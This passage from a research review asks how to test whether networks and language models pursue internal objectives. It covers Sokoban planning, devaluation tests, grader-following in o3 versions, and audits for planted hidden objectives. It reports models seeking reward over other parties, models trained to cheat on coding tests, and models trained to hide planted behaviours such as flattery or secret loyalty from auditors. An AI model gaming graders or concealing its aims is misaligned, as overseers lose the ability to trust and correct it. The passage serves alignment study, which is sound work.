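Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and got similar results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they report that they could predict its moves about 50 steps ahead from its activations. The network also sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

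In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the algorithm from the weights. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them square by square. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Erasing what 59 route-carrying channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

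This is strong evidence of planning, much better than a probe alone could provide, but weaker evidence about what the network ranks. The competition between routes ranks ways of reaching a target. However, every box has to reach some target, and no target is worth more than another. A revaluation test would need a level with more targets than boxes. Researchers could then strengthen the activations that mark one target and see whether the network reroutes boxes to that target from many starting positions.

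### Devaluing an outcome for a language model

We can easily change what an outcome is worth to a language model by changing the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in every run. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the same model picked it up in only 17% of runs, without any retraining.

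The key still influenced the model somewhat. When the model made a wrong move in the version without a door, it moved towards the key 75% of the time. In grids where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This resembles a habit, perhaps one learned from text in which keys are usually worth having. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a model can seem to lack a goal when it only lacks the ability to reach it. The model made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, so a failure to pursue a revalued outcome there might only show that the route was too hard.

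Language models can also pass such tests in a way that rats cannot. Their training text describes how people react when something becomes worthless, and a model can continue that pattern without ranking any outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment to help exclude this explanation. Researchers would train an agent with rewards, devalue one outcome, and test the agent without feedback. They would also give a copy without this training a full written description of it. If the copy made the same choices, the description alone could explain the result.

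They would then switch off the agent's pathway that links cues directly to responses, if they could find it. An agent that had kept responding for the worthless outcome out of habit should now stop. The prompt would stay the same, so the agent's reading of it could not explain the difference.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed instead of what an outcome was worth. If a model aims for a grader's approval, teaching it that the grader rewards something else should redirect its actions, just as a new door redirects the planning network. Their experiment on broken promises found such an effect in a late version of o3. They also ran a larger experiment on coding style choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks.

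They again trained two copies of the model on invented documents with opposite preferences, this time comparing the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law two at a time. The difference between the two copies' code shows which party the model follows. They tested three style features for each of the six pairs of parties, which required 36 trained copies of each of four versions of o3.

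Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more strongly, whichever party it was paired with. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions did not just become more obedient to every authority in the documents.

The researchers considered several other explanations:

- **Better recall.** Later versions mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. The trend remained when the researchers kept only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, but on ten of the tests this left at most 1.1% of the earliest version's answers.
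- **Longer reasoning.** The trend also appeared among answers of similar length.
- **Less believable documents.** Later versions rated the documents as slightly less realistic, but by about the same amount for every party.
- **A link between graders and code.** As a model gets better at programming, code may simply bring graders to mind more readily. Højmark and colleagues suggest pitting the grader against Python's official style guide but have not done so.

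The documents were about invented preferences, so training is unlikely to have given the model a separate habit for each one, which makes this evidence stronger than a test on familiar tasks. But a model could produce all these results by following one general rule, "do what the grader rewards", without ranking outcomes. We could test this by having the grader reward one feature heavily and another slightly, in tasks where the model can include only one of them. A model that ranks outcomes by reward should leave out the feature with the smaller reward, even in combinations it has never seen.

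### Checking a method against a known answer

With most networks, we cannot tell whether a method has found the right objective, because nobody knows what the objective is. Researchers can get round this by planting one. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a language model on invented documents about what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved in the ways the documents said reward models prefer. Because the planted objective is known, researchers can check whether an auditor has found it.

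Højmark and colleagues checked their own method in this way. They trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. An early version of the method, which taught each model about only one party at a time, did not distinguish the three models. For example, when the model trained to please the leadership learned that European law favours a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must agree and adopted the style. If the researchers had not known what the model was trained to do, they might have concluded that it cared about European law.

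Setting two parties against each other mostly solved this problem. The method then identified the right party for the grader and leadership models in all four tests. For the model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader in three of the four. The researchers think the training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but someone using the method on an unfamiliar model would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

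They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention cheating. Redwood had already observed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward more readily than Kimi K2.5, which fits its larger shift.

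In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often auditing methods find a hidden behaviour. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

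Tools for examining the models' internals were less helpful. They improved results somewhat for certain models trained on documents about their behaviour, but made almost no difference for comparable models trained on example conversations. One tool, which adjusted activations to make the model more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3%. A negative audit result is therefore weak evidence of absence.

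Success is also limited evidence of an internal objective. The investigator gets ten guesses, and nine can be wrong without penalty. Most of the planted traits are ways of behaving, and a model can flatter people without ranking any outcomes. Once the investigator has found such a trait, a revaluation test could show whether an objective produces it.

| Test | What a pass supports | What can imitate a pass |
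|---|---|---|
| Devaluing an outcome | The action depends on what its outcome is now worth | New learning during the test; in language models, text about how people react |
| Moving a stored worth | One quantity that ranks outcomes guides many choices | A table with entries for every location; for a simple reversal, a stored direction |
| Changing the routes | The system works out its actions from current beliefs | A table that already covers the new routes |
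| Editing cheese channels | The network steers by where the cheese seems to be | For a claim about worth, any system that takes the goal's location as an input |
| Editing a plan | The stored plan guides later moves | A disturbance that happens to block the usual route |
| Teaching opposed beliefs about the grader | Behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards | A general rule of doing what graders reward; better recall of the documents |
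| Auditing for a planted trait | The method can find traits of this kind | A lucky guess among ten; traces left by the way researchers planted the trait |
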